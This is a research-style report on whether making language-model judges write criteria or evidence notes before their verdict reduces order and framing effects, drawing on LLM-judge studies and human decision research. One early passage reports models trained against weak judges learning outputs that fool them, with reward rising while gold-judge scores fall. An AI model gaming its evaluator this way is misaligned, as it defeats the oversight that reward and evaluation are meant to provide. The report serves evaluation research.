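# Making a language-model judge write a record before its verdict: does it stabilise evaluations?

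## How a language model judges answers, and how unstable verdicts are measured

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades the output of other models. It reads a question and one or more answers, and returns a score or a preference. This practice, called "LLM-as-a-judge", spread because human graders are slow and costly, while older automatic metrics compare an answer with a reference text and so fail on open questions that have many good answers. But a judge's verdict can change for reasons unrelated to what the answers say, such as the order of two answers or an added line about who wrote them.

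One proposed remedy is to make the judge write something before it decides, such as a list of criteria, its own solution to the task or notes on the evidence. The judge must then base its verdict on that text. Researchers have tested whether this makes verdicts more stable and whether it brings them closer to human judgments. A judge can improve on one measure without improving on the other.

### What a judge receives and returns

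In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer alone. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes this as y = LLM(I, Q, R), where I is the instruction to the judge, Q the question, R the candidate answer (the one being judged) and y the score. In pairwise judging, the judge chooses the better of two candidate answers to the same question. The formula becomes y = LLM(I, Q, R₁, R₂), where y is now a preference.

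*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical pairwise prompt. It gives the judge a news article and two summaries, A and B, and asks which summary the judge prefers and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 3. The judge replies with one line of machine-readable text containing a letter and a number. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses typical pointwise judges, which give each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9.

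Both modes have a weakness. When a judge scores a single answer without a reference answer, it has nothing to compare that answer with, and Ye and colleagues warn that context easily sways the score. When a judge compares two answers, it can assess each against the other, but the prompt has to present them in some order, which can affect the verdict.

### Why the verdicts matter

Much of what people believe about which model is better now rests on such verdicts. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of benchmark papers, found that the share using a language model for scoring rose from 25.8% (433 of 1,681) in January to August 2024 to 40.3% (2,309 of 5,734) in the same months of 2026. The share using direct human judging fell from 9.8% to 4.7% over the same period. A benchmark can use several scoring methods, so these figures do not prove that language models replaced human judges.

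*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes how three well-known leaderboards work. On MT-Bench, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) and Arena-Hard (500 prompts), the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and a model's place on the leaderboard depends on how often it wins.

In training, the judge's verdict is used as the reward. The model being trained writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Pointwise judging requires fewer judgements here, because eight sampled answers need only eight scores, while comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders.

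Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the judge in this loop is imperfect. They treated a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and trained other models against those smaller judges. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning, the models in training earned ever higher rewards from them, but the gold-standard judge began to give those models lower scores. Small judges that were reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they give their visible output) did better. However, a small Llama model trained against one of them won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, ahead of several far stronger models, with outputs that fooled the judge.

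### Order effects and framing effects

An order effect is a change of verdict caused only by swapping the order of the two answers. In an example from *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one answer is that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the other is that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. A judge that favours the first answer picks the true claim in one order and the false claim in the other.

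A framing effect is a change of verdict caused by information around the answers. For example, the two claims could stay in the same order while the prompt gains a sentence saying that 90% of people think the second answer is better. If the judge then switches to the false claim, it has followed the reported majority instead of the arithmetic. The added sentence is a framing cue, meaning information that should not affect the verdict. Labels that name an answer's author are another common framing cue.

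Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, put the ideal into a formula. Write X for the texts, C for the cues around them and r for the judge's ranking. The judge is cue-invariant if

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X),

so that once the texts are fixed, a change of labels leaves the probability of every ranking where it was. They ask the same of the judge's written explanation, which should not drift towards the label either.

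Some bad verdicts occur because the judge misreads the quality of the answers, regardless of their order or framing. For example, a judge that cannot compare decimals may choose the false claim in both orders, whatever the majority opinion. Zhou and colleagues call this a judgment error, as distinct from judgment bias, in which the judge reacts to something irrelevant. A procedure that only makes a judge more consistent does not correct judgment errors.

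### Writing a record before the verdict

In this report, the record is the text that a judge must write before its verdict. Commit-then-judge means any procedure in which the judge writes a record and then bases its verdict on it. Researchers use other names for particular versions, such as evidence lock, evaluation plan and Proof-Before-Preference. These versions differ in four design choices.

Records can differ in four ways. The first is their content, which may be criteria, a reference answer, reasoning, part scores or evidence notes. (A written list of criteria for checking answers is called a rubric.) The second is what the judge has seen when it writes the record. The order of the answers can affect notes that the judge takes with both answers in view, but not criteria that it writes from the question alone. The third is whether the judge may revise the record, and the fourth is whether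 the answers are still available at the step that produces the verdict. A locked record is the strict case of the last two, because nobody may change it and the final step is meant to use nothing else.

In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) built three versions that differ mainly in the last choices. The Proof-Before-Preference procedure of Tapwal and colleagues and the "reflection" procedure of Zarei and colleagues cover the rest of the range.

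| Procedure | What the judge records | What it has seen by then | Can the record change? | Does the final step use the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured one-call judging | Criteria and exact evidence from both answers | Question and both answers | Not frozen; record and verdict form one reply | Yes |
| Evidence lock | Strengths, errors and evidence, with no winner | Question and both answers | No | No |
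| Pointwise lock | A separate assessment of each answer | Question and one answer at a time | No | No |
| Proof-Before-Preference | A short note for each answer and criterion, with cited passages | Source text and both summaries | No | No, scores rest on the notes |
| Reflection before comparison | A paragraph per criterion on each summary, with no winner | Article and one summary at a time | No | Yes |

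The table shows only what an observer can check. A reasoning model may choose a winner in its hidden reasoning before it writes any of the record, so a record that appears before the verdict may still have been written after the decision. Singh therefore split the locked procedures into separate calls, which at least controls what the model can see at the final step.

### Two measures that come apart

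Stability under a swap is easy to define. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, judge each pair twice, once with answer A first and once with B first, and note which answer wins each time. The pair counts as a flip if the two winners differ. Order inconsistency is the share of pairs that flip:

order inconsistency = (1/N) Σ 1[c_AB ≠ c_BA],

where N is the number of pairs, c_AB and c_BA are the winners in the two orders, and the bracket counts 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Nobody needs to know the right answer to compute it.

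Agreement does need an outside standard. It is the share of verdicts that match the human preference label, and Singh averages it over both orders. Take two judges and 100 pairs on which people have marked the better answer:

| | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Flips | Agreement | Order inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70% | 20% |
| Judge Y | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 0% |

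When a pair flips, the judge picks a different answer in each order, so exactly one verdict is right and the pair contributes half a point. Judge X therefore scores 60 + 10 = 70, the same as Y. In general, if ties are impossible, agreement is r + f/2, where r is the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders and f is the share that flip. Since r cannot exceed 1 − f, agreement cannot exceed 1 − f/2, so a judge that flips on 20% of pairs can reach at most 90%.

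The formula also shows that stabilising a judge does not necessarily improve its agreement. If a procedure stops X from flipping and settles all 20 flipped pairs correctly, agreement rises to 80%. If it settles them all wrongly, agreement falls to 60%. If it settles half correctly and half wrongly, X becomes perfectly stable, like Y, but its agreement stays at 70%.

Real judges behave somewhat like this. Shaik and colleagues ran four small open models on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark that supplies a reference verdict for each pair. The models' verdicts flipped on 31.5% to 50.4% of pairs. On those pairs, the verdict from the original order matched the reference 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. On the pairs that did not flip, it matched only 60% to 69% of the time, so roughly a third of the stable verdicts were wrong.

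Pointwise judges, which have no answer order to swap, can also be consistent without agreeing closely with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges each scored 300 answers three times, and their scores hardly changed between runs. The better judge's scores correlated only weakly with the ratings of nine people (a Pearson coefficient of 0.340, where 1 is a perfect linear match), and both judges scored too generously.

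In the extreme case, a judge that answers "tie" to every pair is perfectly consistent but doesn't show which answer is better. To guard against this, Zarei and colleagues also measure winner coverage, the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders, which is zero for such a judge.

Some flips have nothing to do with answer order, because a judge can change its verdict when given the identical prompt again. A swap rate is therefore more informative alongside a repeat rate, the share of verdicts that change when the same prompt is repeated. Ayyagari re-ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, which should make a model's output repeatable, yet between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and benchmark. In an experiment by Shaik and colleagues, repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping the order changed 19 to 47.

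A judge's agreement with people depends on how much people agree among themselves. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compares the verdicts of two recent models on research ideas with those of human annotators. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the human verdict exactly 63.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 65.0% of the time. Two humans matched each other only 44.0% of the time. In most mismatches, one of the two verdicts was a tie, and opposite preferences were rare.

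### How large order effects are now

The November 2026 study of summary judging by Zarei and colleagues is a hard test. They took 200 science articles that the Guardian published between July and October 2025 and had four open-weight models summarise each one. At first the longer summary won about 74% of comparisons, so they held every summary to roughly a tenth of its article's length, which cut that figure to 57%. Each of four judges compared all six pairs of summaries per article, 1,200 pairs in total, in both orders. They ran the whole experiment twice, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them.

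Under forced choice, where the judge must name A or B, between 24% and 53% of pairs flipped. By the formula above, a judge that flips on 53% of pairs can be right at most about 73% of the time.

They then let the judge give a third reply, "equal". This should help, because a judge that cannot tell which of two summaries is better no longer has to guess. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each outcome.

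| Judge | Article's place | Flips, forced choice | Total inconsistency with "equal" | Reversed winner | "Equal" in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 28.0 | 37.7 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 45.9 | 42.8 | 42.1 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 27.1 | 39.2 | 12.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 48.6 | 57.2 | 32.3 | 24.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 25.2 | 38.6 | 14.3 | 24.2 |
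| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 23.7 | 31.4 | 18.1 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 53.2 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 32.7 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 0.0 |

Outright reversals fell in seven of the eight settings, but total inconsistency rose in six, because judges now said "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. All six increases were larger than the differences between identical re-runs, which were at most 5.3 points, though the re-runs covered only the layout with the article last. DeepSeek-V3.1 was an exception. It used "equal" in only one of the 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its flips rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, because merely having the option in the prompt pushed it further towards the first summary.

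The direction of the bias depended on the layout. In seven of eight settings, the judge tended to favour the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. Zarei and colleagues interpret position as a fallback that decides the verdict when the judge has too little else to base it on.

They also tried a written record (the reflection procedure in the table of versions above). The judge first comments on each summary separately, under four criteria (consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency), without naming a winner. It then uses the same two comments when comparing the summaries in either order. Together, the record and the "equal" option cut total inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging that used neither. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini's total inconsistency fell from 82.2%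 to 36.4%.

Ties account for most of this large drop. Under the combined procedure, the judges called 51% to 67% of cases equal in both orders and named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. Adding reflection to a judge that already had the "equal" option raised the share of consistent winners by at most about four points, and lowered it in half the settings. Without the "equal" option, reflection reduced flips in five settings and increased them in three. The summaries were close in length and content, so many of the ties may well be correct, but the experiment can't show whether they are because it has no human labels and measures only stability.

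Close pairs also help explain why these rates are so high. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested judges on texts that teachers had ranked for readability, and found position bias mostly where the two texts had similar rankings. In the Guardian set, though, the pairs whose verdicts flipped were barely more similar in wording or structure than those whose verdicts did not, so textual similarity is a poor guide to which pairs are hard for a judge.

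Stronger judges on more varied material flip less often. Singh ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both with reasoning on, over 1,500 pairs from three sets of human preferences. Under ordinary judging, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was inconsistent on 10.9% of pairs and agreed with people on 75.3%, while GPT-5 was inconsistent on 8.3% and agreed with people on 75.8%. Zhou and colleagues instead measured how often a judge that correctly chose the better answer when it came first failed to choose it when it came second. The rate was 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 9.1% for o4-mini and 9.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 25.4% for Kimi-K2 and 45.8% for the small Qwen3-8B.

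The problem persists in newer models, at least where the criterion is vague. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Claude Opus 4.8 judged pairs of research ideas for significance and clarity, and kept its verdict in only 72.3% to 76.0% of comparisons when the order was swapped. It was steadier on novelty and feasibility. The usual first remedy is to run both orders and combine the results, which doubles the number of judge calls.

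### How far a label can move a verdict

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) measured framing effects by attaching invented labels to real answers. They drew 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 from LitBench, a set of short creative pieces. They added one sentence about each answer after the pair, for example that a person wrote Response 1 and a language model generated Response 2. Six judges saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time and the answers in the same order.

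The measure captures only the net change in verdicts. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 65 of 100 comparisons when the label dates it to 2025, and in 35 when the label dates it to 1950. This 30-point shift means that at least 30% of the verdicts changed. The true share may be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

On ELI5, date labels shifted verdicts towards the "2025" answer by 13 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 30 for GPT-4o, 32 for Qwen3-235B, and 37 for both Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On LitBench, the shift ranged from 9 to 71 points and was largest for Claude 3 Haiku. Authorship labels had a smaller effect on ELI5, shifting verdicts 6 or 7 points towards the "human" answer for GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama, but they shifted verdicts by 7 to 45 points on LitBench. Education labels produced the largest effect, moving Qwen's verdicts 74 points towards creative pieces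 attributed to an "educated" author. Gender and ethnicity labels moved verdicts by at most 8 points, in no consistent direction.

The judges' written reasons rarely mentioned the date or the authorship label. On each dataset, four of the six judges never mentioned the date. On ELI5, Gemma and Qwen mentioned it in 46% and 57% of their reasons, yet both still shifted by more than 30 points. Reasons mentioned the authorship label in at most 2% of cases. A reader who checked the reasons for bias would therefore have found almost no sign of it.

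This experiment is limited as evidence about commit-then-judge in two ways. First, a date can be relevant to a factual explanation, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date, so it is not absurd for a judge to give it some weight. That defence is much weaker for a short story. Second, the prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the reasons were justifications after the fact. The experiment did not test whether a judge that writes its reasons first would resist the label.

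The six judges date from 2024 and 2025, but later work finds the same kind of effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labels that attributed a research proposal to the judge itself or to another author shifted the scores of identical proposals, while the true authorship made no significant difference. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tests how judges that inspect the log of another system's actions respond to a note added to the material. A note that asserts a fault influences the judge much more than one that asks it to check for a fault. The effect is larger when the wording is more confident, and it is largest when the note is attributed to a domain expert and smallest when it is attributed to an earlier model judge. A note that names a source but asserts nothing has about as much effect as meaningless text of the same length. On four of five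 datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did.

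## Why committing first should help, and what tests on people found

Suppose a reader compares two summaries of an article. One is short and accurate, the other is fuller but contains a mistake, and a label attributes the short one to an expert. The reader expects the expert's summary to be better and decides that accuracy matters most. Had the label been on the fuller summary, the same reader might have decided that coverage matters most and that the mistake was minor. The reader understands both summaries correctly in either case, but the label changes the standard they apply and therefore their verdict.

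The argument for committing first starts from this freedom. An early impression can affect how people read later evidence, so that a vague sentence seems subtle in one text and careless in another. It can also lead them to adjust the criteria to favour the text they prefer. Writing down "accuracy first, then coverage" before judging stops them from picking criteria to suit the verdict, and noting a mistake makes it hard to overlook.

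This works only if the judge writes the record before knowing which candidate it will favour. Otherwise, that preference will shape the record too. The record must also bind the verdict, since a judge who can drop a rule is as free as before. Finally, the record must include every criterion needed to reach the right verdict. If it binds the judge to coverage alone, the verdicts will be consistent but wrong whenever accuracy should have decided the case.

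### Fixing the standard in advance

The best-known test comes from hiring. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to evaluate male and female applicants for jobs with a gender stereotype, such as chief of police. The evaluators saw the same strengths in men and women, but rated a credential as more important for a stereotypically male job when the male applicant had it. When evaluators committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

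The samples were small, however, and the underlying bias did not reappear in a larger replication in 2020. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, combined materials from the 2005 study and a follow-up in *Creative destruction in science*. Male evaluators now favoured female candidates, and the candidate's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Evaluators who considered themselves highly objective still adjusted the criteria, but in favour of women. The team did not rerun the experiment on commitment, so that finding still rests on the original sample.

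A 2019 experiment by Charles Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed, is better evidence. Ebersole recruited parents and people who expected to become parents, and showed them studies of whether home care or day care is better for children. The studies used either random assignment or statistical matching. Some participants had to say which method they considered more valid before they saw any results. Participants who had not committed rejected a study's method when its results contradicted their beliefs about child care, but this effect disappeared among those who had committed.

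These participants already held their beliefs when they committed, but commitment could still work because they did not yet know which method would support their side. A record can therefore help a judge who is already biased, provided the judge can't tell in advance which verdict the record will support.

The reanalysis also separated what participants believed from what they hoped. Some thought home care was better but used day care or planned to, so they had reason to hope that the research would favour day care. Their beliefs predicted how they rated the methods, but their hopes did not. For language-model judges, the argument for commitment therefore requires only an expectation about the result, not a preference for one.

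### Two procedures built on the idea

Forensic examiners face a similar problem when they compare a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a clear print from a suspect. The clear print can suggest which details to look for in the smudge. Under linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, the examiner analyses and documents the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. The examiner may revise those notes later, but only within limits, and must document each change.

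In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) proposed the mediating assessments protocol for decisions such as whether to buy a company. The decision-makers list the relevant assessments in advance, make each one separately, and hold back any overall opinion until all are complete. They then use their judgement, not a formula, to reach the decision. The assessments inform the decision but don't determine it, so the protocol is a much looser form of commitment than a locked record.

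Both are proposals for practice, not controlled trials. The case for the forensic procedure relies largely on evidence that context can sway examiners, and the case for the business protocol relies largely on research into structured job interviews.

### Writing a rule and receiving one

*A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of such methods. It tested 30 of the bias-reduction methods that researchers submitted, in four rounds with more than 20,000 people in total. Participants accepted or rejected 64 applicants to an imaginary honour society. Each application showed two grade averages, an interview score, a rating for recommendation letters and a photograph. Half the applicants were slightly better qualified, with scores that summed to 14 instead of 13 on a common scale. The photograph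 was irrelevant, but participants held attractive applicants to a lower standard.

Several submissions used some form of commitment. In some, participants wrote their own rule for accepting applicants, and in others the researchers supplied one. The table gives results from the second round, which had about 400 people per condition. The leniency gap is how much lower the standard was for attractive applicants, so zero means the same standard for everyone.

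| Preparation | Author of the rule | Correct decisions | Leniency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 0.12 |
| 32 practice decisions with feedback | – | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Minimum scores, set from the known range | Participant | 66.7% | 0.10 |
| Rule based on estimated averages | Participant | 67.4% | 0.04 |
| Rule based on one qualification | Participant | 65.0% | 0.06 |
| Accept if at least two of three cut-offs are met | Researchers | 80.3% | 0.02 |
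| Accept if above average overall | Researchers | 73.7% | 0.01 |
| Two cut-offs, with leeway for near misses | Researchers | 64.5% | 0.00 |

Rules that participants wrote for themselves had little effect. Of the five submissions of this kind in the first round, two had no reliable effect on bias or accuracy, and one of those two had explicitly taught participants about the benefits of committing in advance. The other three went into the second round, where two reduced bias again, but only slightly. None of the three improved accuracy, and the rule based on a single qualification reduced it.

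Two of the supplied rules did far better, raising accuracy by about 6 and 12 points. Both came with practice and feedback, but practice with feedback alone added only 1.4 points, so the rules themselves probably account for most of the gain. But the rule in the last row of the table left out the recommendation letters, and people who used it made more mistakes than people with no rule, although they treated attractive and unattractive applicants almost identically. Roy and colleagues dropped it from later rounds because it led people to treat more applicants unfairly overall, even though the unfairness no longer favoured one group.

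A good rule can also protect against more than one bias. In the third round, applications carried a political party's logo as well as a photograph, and participants favoured their own party. In the control group, party accounted for about 17% of the relevant variation in the standards people applied, compared with about 3% among those with the two-out-of-three rule. The effect of attractiveness was also smaller with the rule.

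The experiment did not fully meet the conditions for commitment. Participants saw every application, including the photograph, for one second before making any decisions, and those who based a rule on estimated averages wrote it after that glimpse. Nothing forced anyone to follow a rule, and the researchers did not check whether people did. People who wrote their own rules may therefore have done poorly because the rules were bad or because they abandoned good ones. In a separate submission, telling participants that they would have to justify a decision afterwards changed neither accuracy nor bias.

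### How answering step by step can create an order effect

Some forms of record ask for a judgment after each piece of evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) predicts that this can make people more sensitive to order. In the model, a person holds a current belief and adjusts it whenever a new item arrives. Write S for the belief, from 0 to 1, and s for the strength of the new item, from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). When the person judges each item as evidence for or against a claim, the rule is

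new S = S + α · S · s, if the item is unfavourable,

new S = S + β · (1 − S) · s, if the item is favourable,

where α and β, also between 0 and 1, measure sensitivity to unfavourable and favourable evidence. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, put the rule in words: the higher the current belief, the more it loses to bad news and the less it gains from good news.

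For example, a person might start at 0.5, be fully sensitive to both kinds of evidence (α = β = 1), and receive one favourable item of strength 0.6 and one unfavourable item of strength −0.6.

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, then unfavourable | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Unfavourable, then favourable | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The evidence is the same in both orders, but the final belief falls above 0.5 when the good news comes last and below 0.5 when the bad news does. Psychologists call this a recency effect. When the good news comes first, it raises the belief to 0.80, which leaves more room for the bad news to lower it.

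With full sensitivity, the gap between the two final beliefs is the product of the two strengths, whatever the starting belief. Here it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Two weaker items, of strength 0.2 and −0.2, would produce a gap of only 0.04. If both items are favourable, order makes no difference. For example, strengths of 0.6 and 0.2 take the belief from 0.5 to 0.84 whichever comes first.

A person who reads both items and answers once can weigh them together. Two equal and opposite items then cancel, and the belief stays at 0.5 in either order. But Hogarth and Einhorn think order can still affect a single final answer. With short and simple material, they expect people to anchor on the first item and give it too much weight. With complex material, they expect people to update as they read, even when nobody asks them to.

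Experiments support the central prediction. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency effects when items of evidence conflicted, and larger effects when the items were further apart in value, as the product rule implies. The effects persisted even after training to help participants understand the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the model to auditors, who take in evidence piece by piece. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues used it in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* to study experts who give a probability estimate after each piece of information.

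The danger in designing a record is asking for a provisional verdict after each item, because the next item is then weighed against that verdict. If the record contains only notes on each item, with no overall opinion, the evidence can be weighed together at the end.

### When explaining a preference changes it

Writing reasons can also make a choice worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every course on every attribute. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did.

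Wilson and Schooler give a different explanation for each result. Analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, which people then use to choose. Rating many attributes can instead make the alternatives look more alike, because each has good and bad points. The second result is directly relevant to records made of part scores, although the students were stating their own preferences, not grading someone else's work.

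Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* that agreement with experts is a questionable standard for taste. A person who prefers a different jam from the experts has made no mistake. They therefore tested whether people came to regret their choices. Forty-three female students looked at five posters, two reproducing works by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each then chose a poster to take home.

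In the control group, 95% chose one of the paintings, compared with 64% of the students who had written reasons. When an experimenter telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the students who had written reasons were less satisfied with their posters. The effect can't have come from pressure to match a written record, because the experimenter had thrown the reasons in a bin before the students rated the posters, and the students chose in private.

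Wilson and colleagues suggest that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be what drove their first reaction. Someone who likes a Monet may find it easiest to say that a haystack is a dull subject, and then lower their opinion of the painting to match. Over the following weeks, the original reaction returns. Earlier work on political attitudes suggests that knowledge protects against this effect. People who knew little about politics changed their views after analysing their reasons, but knowledgeable people did not.

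### What carries over to a language model

A person can write down criteria before opening the applications, but a language model receives its whole prompt before it writes a word, so a label in the prompt can affect the criteria as easily as the verdict. Asking for the record first in a single reply therefore doesn't meet the condition that the record be written before the judge sees the biasing information.

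Separate calls can meet this condition more completely than any procedure for people. Roy's participants could not forget a photograph they had glimpsed, but a model has no access to answers that the prompt leaves out. It still has the preferences it acquired in training, however. A judge that favours long answers could list "thoroughness" as a criterion before it has seen any answer, and could then predict fairly well which answers the record will favour.

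Binding is also easier to enforce on a model. A locked record enforces it by design, whereas Roy and colleagues could only ask people to follow a rule. Strict binding makes omissions more harmful because a strength left out of the record cannot affect the final call, as the admission rule without recommendation letters showed.

The belief-adjustment model applies less directly to a language-model judge, which may not form a running belief if it reads everything at once. But a prompt that asks for a provisional score after each answer can create something similar, because the judge reads that score when it writes the next one. It would take an experiment to show whether the scores follow Hogarth and Einhorn's rule, but a procedure can avoid the risk by keeping provisional winners out of the record.

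The problem that Wilson and Schooler found does not depend on reading order. If a judge's notes cover only what is easy to put into words, they may record a factual slip but miss whether a story is moving. That risk should be greatest for creative writing and smallest for questions whose answers the judge can check.

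## Writing the criteria before reading the answers

The most direct way to stop a judge from fitting its criteria to a favourite answer is to have it write the criteria before it sees any answers. In the first call, the judge reads only the task and writes a rubric or an evaluation plan. A plan lists the steps for checking an answer and may include a reference answer. In the second call, the judge reads the task, the rubric or plan, and the candidate answers, then works through the rubric or plan and gives its verdict.

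Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. The task contains a sentence about a French pub called The Phoenix and asks only for its name and type. The judge's plan is to check that each answer gives both attributes, matches the sentence and adds nothing else. Answer A also lists the location and price range, while answer B gives just the name and type. The plan treats A's extra details as errors, so B wins, whereas a judge without a plan might have rewarded A for being more complete. The judge also marks both answers down for giving the type as "pub" when the plan expects "French pub", so this doesn't affect the verdict.

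Saha and colleagues express the ideal procedure as a formula. Write x for the task, a and b for the answers in the order shown, z for the plan, e for the judge's step-by-step execution of the plan, and y for the verdict:

Pr(y | x, a, b) = Σ_z Σ_e Pr(y | e, z, x, a, b) · Pr(e | z, x, a, b) · Pr(z | x).

The last term, the probability of the plan, contains neither a nor b, so swapping the answers or changing the label on one of them can't affect which plan the judge writes. The other two terms contain the answers, so the answers' order and labels can still affect how the judge applies the plan. A plan can make verdicts more stable only indirectly, by leaving less for the judge to decide once it sees the answers. Using the same plan for both orders also helps, because a judge that writes a new plan each time may produce two different ones by chance.

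### How much it matters who writes the rubric

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested whether models can write good criteria from the task alone. They selected 1,147 pairs from existing collections of human preferences, covering chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. A pair qualified if it met at least one of these conditions:

- The task combined several requirements, including unstated ones. For example, an explanation of blockchain for grandparents should avoid jargon.
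- The worse answer looked better on the surface, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone.
- Judge models made at least two distinct reasoning errors when they evaluated the pair.

Human experts then wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the candidate answers. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their rubrics and removed anything subjective or unnecessary. Each item is a yes-or-no question about one requirement, and most rubrics have four to six items.

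The table shows each judge's accuracy (its percentage agreement with the human labels) with no rubric, with a rubric that the judge wrote from the task, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
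| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Guessing would score 50%. Some judges do worse than that without a rubric because the pairs are chosen to mislead them, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary pairs.

Self-written rubrics improved DeepSeek-v3.2 by 19 points, but the five strongest baseline judges by only 1.6 to 4.4 points. Even these gains may overstate the value of the criteria, because the judges without a rubric gave a verdict with no explicit reasoning, and writing anything might have helped. Human rubrics added a further 22 to 28 points. The same judges applied both kinds of rubric, so this gap comes from what the rubrics contain.

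The small benefit from self-written rubrics disappeared in a later test. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, ran five judges on RubricBench and found an average accuracy of 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with a self-written one. GPT-4o-mini fell from 56.1% to 51.8%, although it had improved in the original experiment. Its score without a rubric was also 16 points higher than in that experiment, so the wording of the prompt probably matters a great deal. On three ordinary benchmarks, self-written rubrics reduced GPT-OSS-120B's average accuracy from 87.0% to 78.5%.

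A poor rubric misleads people too. Zhang and colleagues asked two experienced annotators to judge 100 of the pairs. The annotators were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by humans, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. On the same pairs, Gemini scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own.

Giving the model more attempts did not close the gap between its own criteria and human ones. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, and rounds of revision did not help either. Adding more human criteria did help, raising Gemini-3-Flash's score from 75.4% with two per task to 85.3% with eight.

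Zhang and colleagues compared the rubrics from five automatic methods with the human ones, using another model to match the items. The automatic rubrics covered 26% to 54% of the human requirements, and 54% to 76% of their items matched nothing in the human rubric. The matching was strict, so an unmatched item isn't necessarily bad. But in a separate comparison, model-written items were more often unnecessary to the task than human-written ones (17.9% against 10.1%) and more often extremely rigid (12.8% against 7.7%).

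RubricBench measures accuracy but does not report order inconsistency. By the formula from the first section, a judge that is 85% accurate on average across both orders could still change its verdict on as many as 30% of pairs when the answers are swapped.

### A rubric that reverses the right verdict

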